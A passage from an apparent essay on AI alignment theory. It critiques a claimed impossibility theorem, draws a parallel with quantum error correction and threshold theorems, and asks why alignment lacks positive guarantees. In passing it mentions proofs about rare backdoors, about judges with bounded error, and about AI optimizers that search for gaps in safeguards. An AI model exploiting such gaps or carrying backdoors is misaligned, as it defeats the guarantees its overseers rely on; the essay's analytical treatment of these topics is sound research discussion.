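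A separate theorem is meant to extend impossibility results from perfect safety to every error rate above zero. It states that for any tolerance $\epsilon$, the models with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ take up no volume in the space of possible models. This cannot be right, because when $\epsilon$ is 100%, those models fill the whole space. The proof wrongly treats the models that meet a loose limit as a subset of those that meet a strict one.

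The theorem's own conditions also count against it. One rules out any argument that relies on the allowed error being exactly zero. Another requires a model's error rate to change continuously with its parameters. So if a perfectly safe model exists, all models close enough to it have an error rate below $\epsilon$, and these models normally occupy a nonzero volume of parameter space. In Yao's simulation, only 0.372% of 50,000 random decision rules had a hazard probability below 0.01, but training does not have to pick rules at random.

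### Early doubts about quantum computing

Quantum computing once seemed to face a similarly fundamental obstacle. A digital circuit resets its signals to 0 or 1 at every step, but a quantum computer cannot, because its qubits have to hold intermediate states. In *Is Quantum Mechanics Useful?* (1995), the physicist Rolf Landauer therefore expected small errors to build up, as they do in an analogue machine.

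In *Maintaining Coherence in Quantum Computers* (1995), William Unruh calculated how long a quantum computation could last before its surroundings disturbed it. The limit he found depends on temperature, and longer computations would need much better isolation for the qubits. At a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, the limit is less than a billionth of a second.

Peter Shor published the first quantum error-correcting code in 1995. One apparent obstacle was a 1982 theorem that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, which means a quantum computer cannot keep three copies and take a majority vote. Shor's code corrects errors without violating the theorem because it makes no copies. It spreads the state of one qubit over nine and measures only how the nine qubits compare with one another, which reveals errors without revealing the state.

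These measurements also deal with small errors. Suppose each gate turns a qubit 0.01 radians too far, and a total error of $\theta$ gives the wrong result with probability $\sin^2\theta$. After 100 steps without correction, the errors can add up to 1 radian, which gives the wrong result about 71% of the time. If the computer checks after each step, the measurement either returns the qubit to its correct state or flips it completely, and the probability of a flip is only about one in 10,000. Flips then occur in about 1% of runs, and the code can correct them.

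With error correction, a machine can undo small errors without destroying the computation, which Landauer had assumed was impossible. Error correction also removes the need for the qubits to stay undisturbed from start to finish, a requirement assumed in Unruh's limit.

Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond already knew about error-correcting codes when they published *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?* in August 1996, but they expected error correction to become exceedingly difficult with more than a few gates. The threshold theorem answered this objection in principle. They were still right that the engineering would be difficult, since convincing demonstrations of error correction below the threshold came only in the 2020s.

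This history offers alignment researchers only a little encouragement. The early doubts were estimates of how particular kinds of machine would behave, not proofs about every possible machine. Physicists could also measure the noise in their devices, change the hardware and measure again. They found that the noise was mostly limited in the way the theorems require, although Kalai still doubts that this will hold for large machines. Noise also does not search for gaps, unlike an AI system under optimization. The precedent shows that a negative argument can fail because of a hidden assumption, but many negative results, including the no-cloning theorem, have never been overcome.

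### Why are there so few positive results?

None of the negative results proves that alignment cannot have a threshold theorem. They do count against the most ambitious guarantees, which would cover any model on any prompt with no limit on its errors, but fault-tolerance theorems have never offered anything comparable.

Another explanation is that few people have tried. Interest in security amplification faded within a few years, and the first theorem about efficient debate came five years after debate was proposed. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) partly blames the shortage of guarantees on theoretical frameworks that fit only particular toy scenarios. Quantum computing researchers moved faster, proving the first threshold theorems within about three years of Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring large numbers, which gave physicists a strong reason to want them.

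More work does not always produce stronger guarantees. Researchers have written thousands of papers on inputs that fool image classifiers, but they still have no realistic bound on what an attacker can do.

The best explanation for the lack of a threshold theorem is that nobody has found the right error model. Researchers have proved positive theorems for rare backdoors, for judges with limited errors and for decisions with low stakes. There are enough theorems to suggest that neglect is not the main problem, but most of them assume limits that nobody can show hold for real AI systems.

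Neglect probably still plays a part, because theorists have little reason to work on a problem that has no agreed assumptions. The errors of capable optimizers may also have no useful bound. In that case there is no right error model, and the pessimists are correct even though none of their current theorems proves it.
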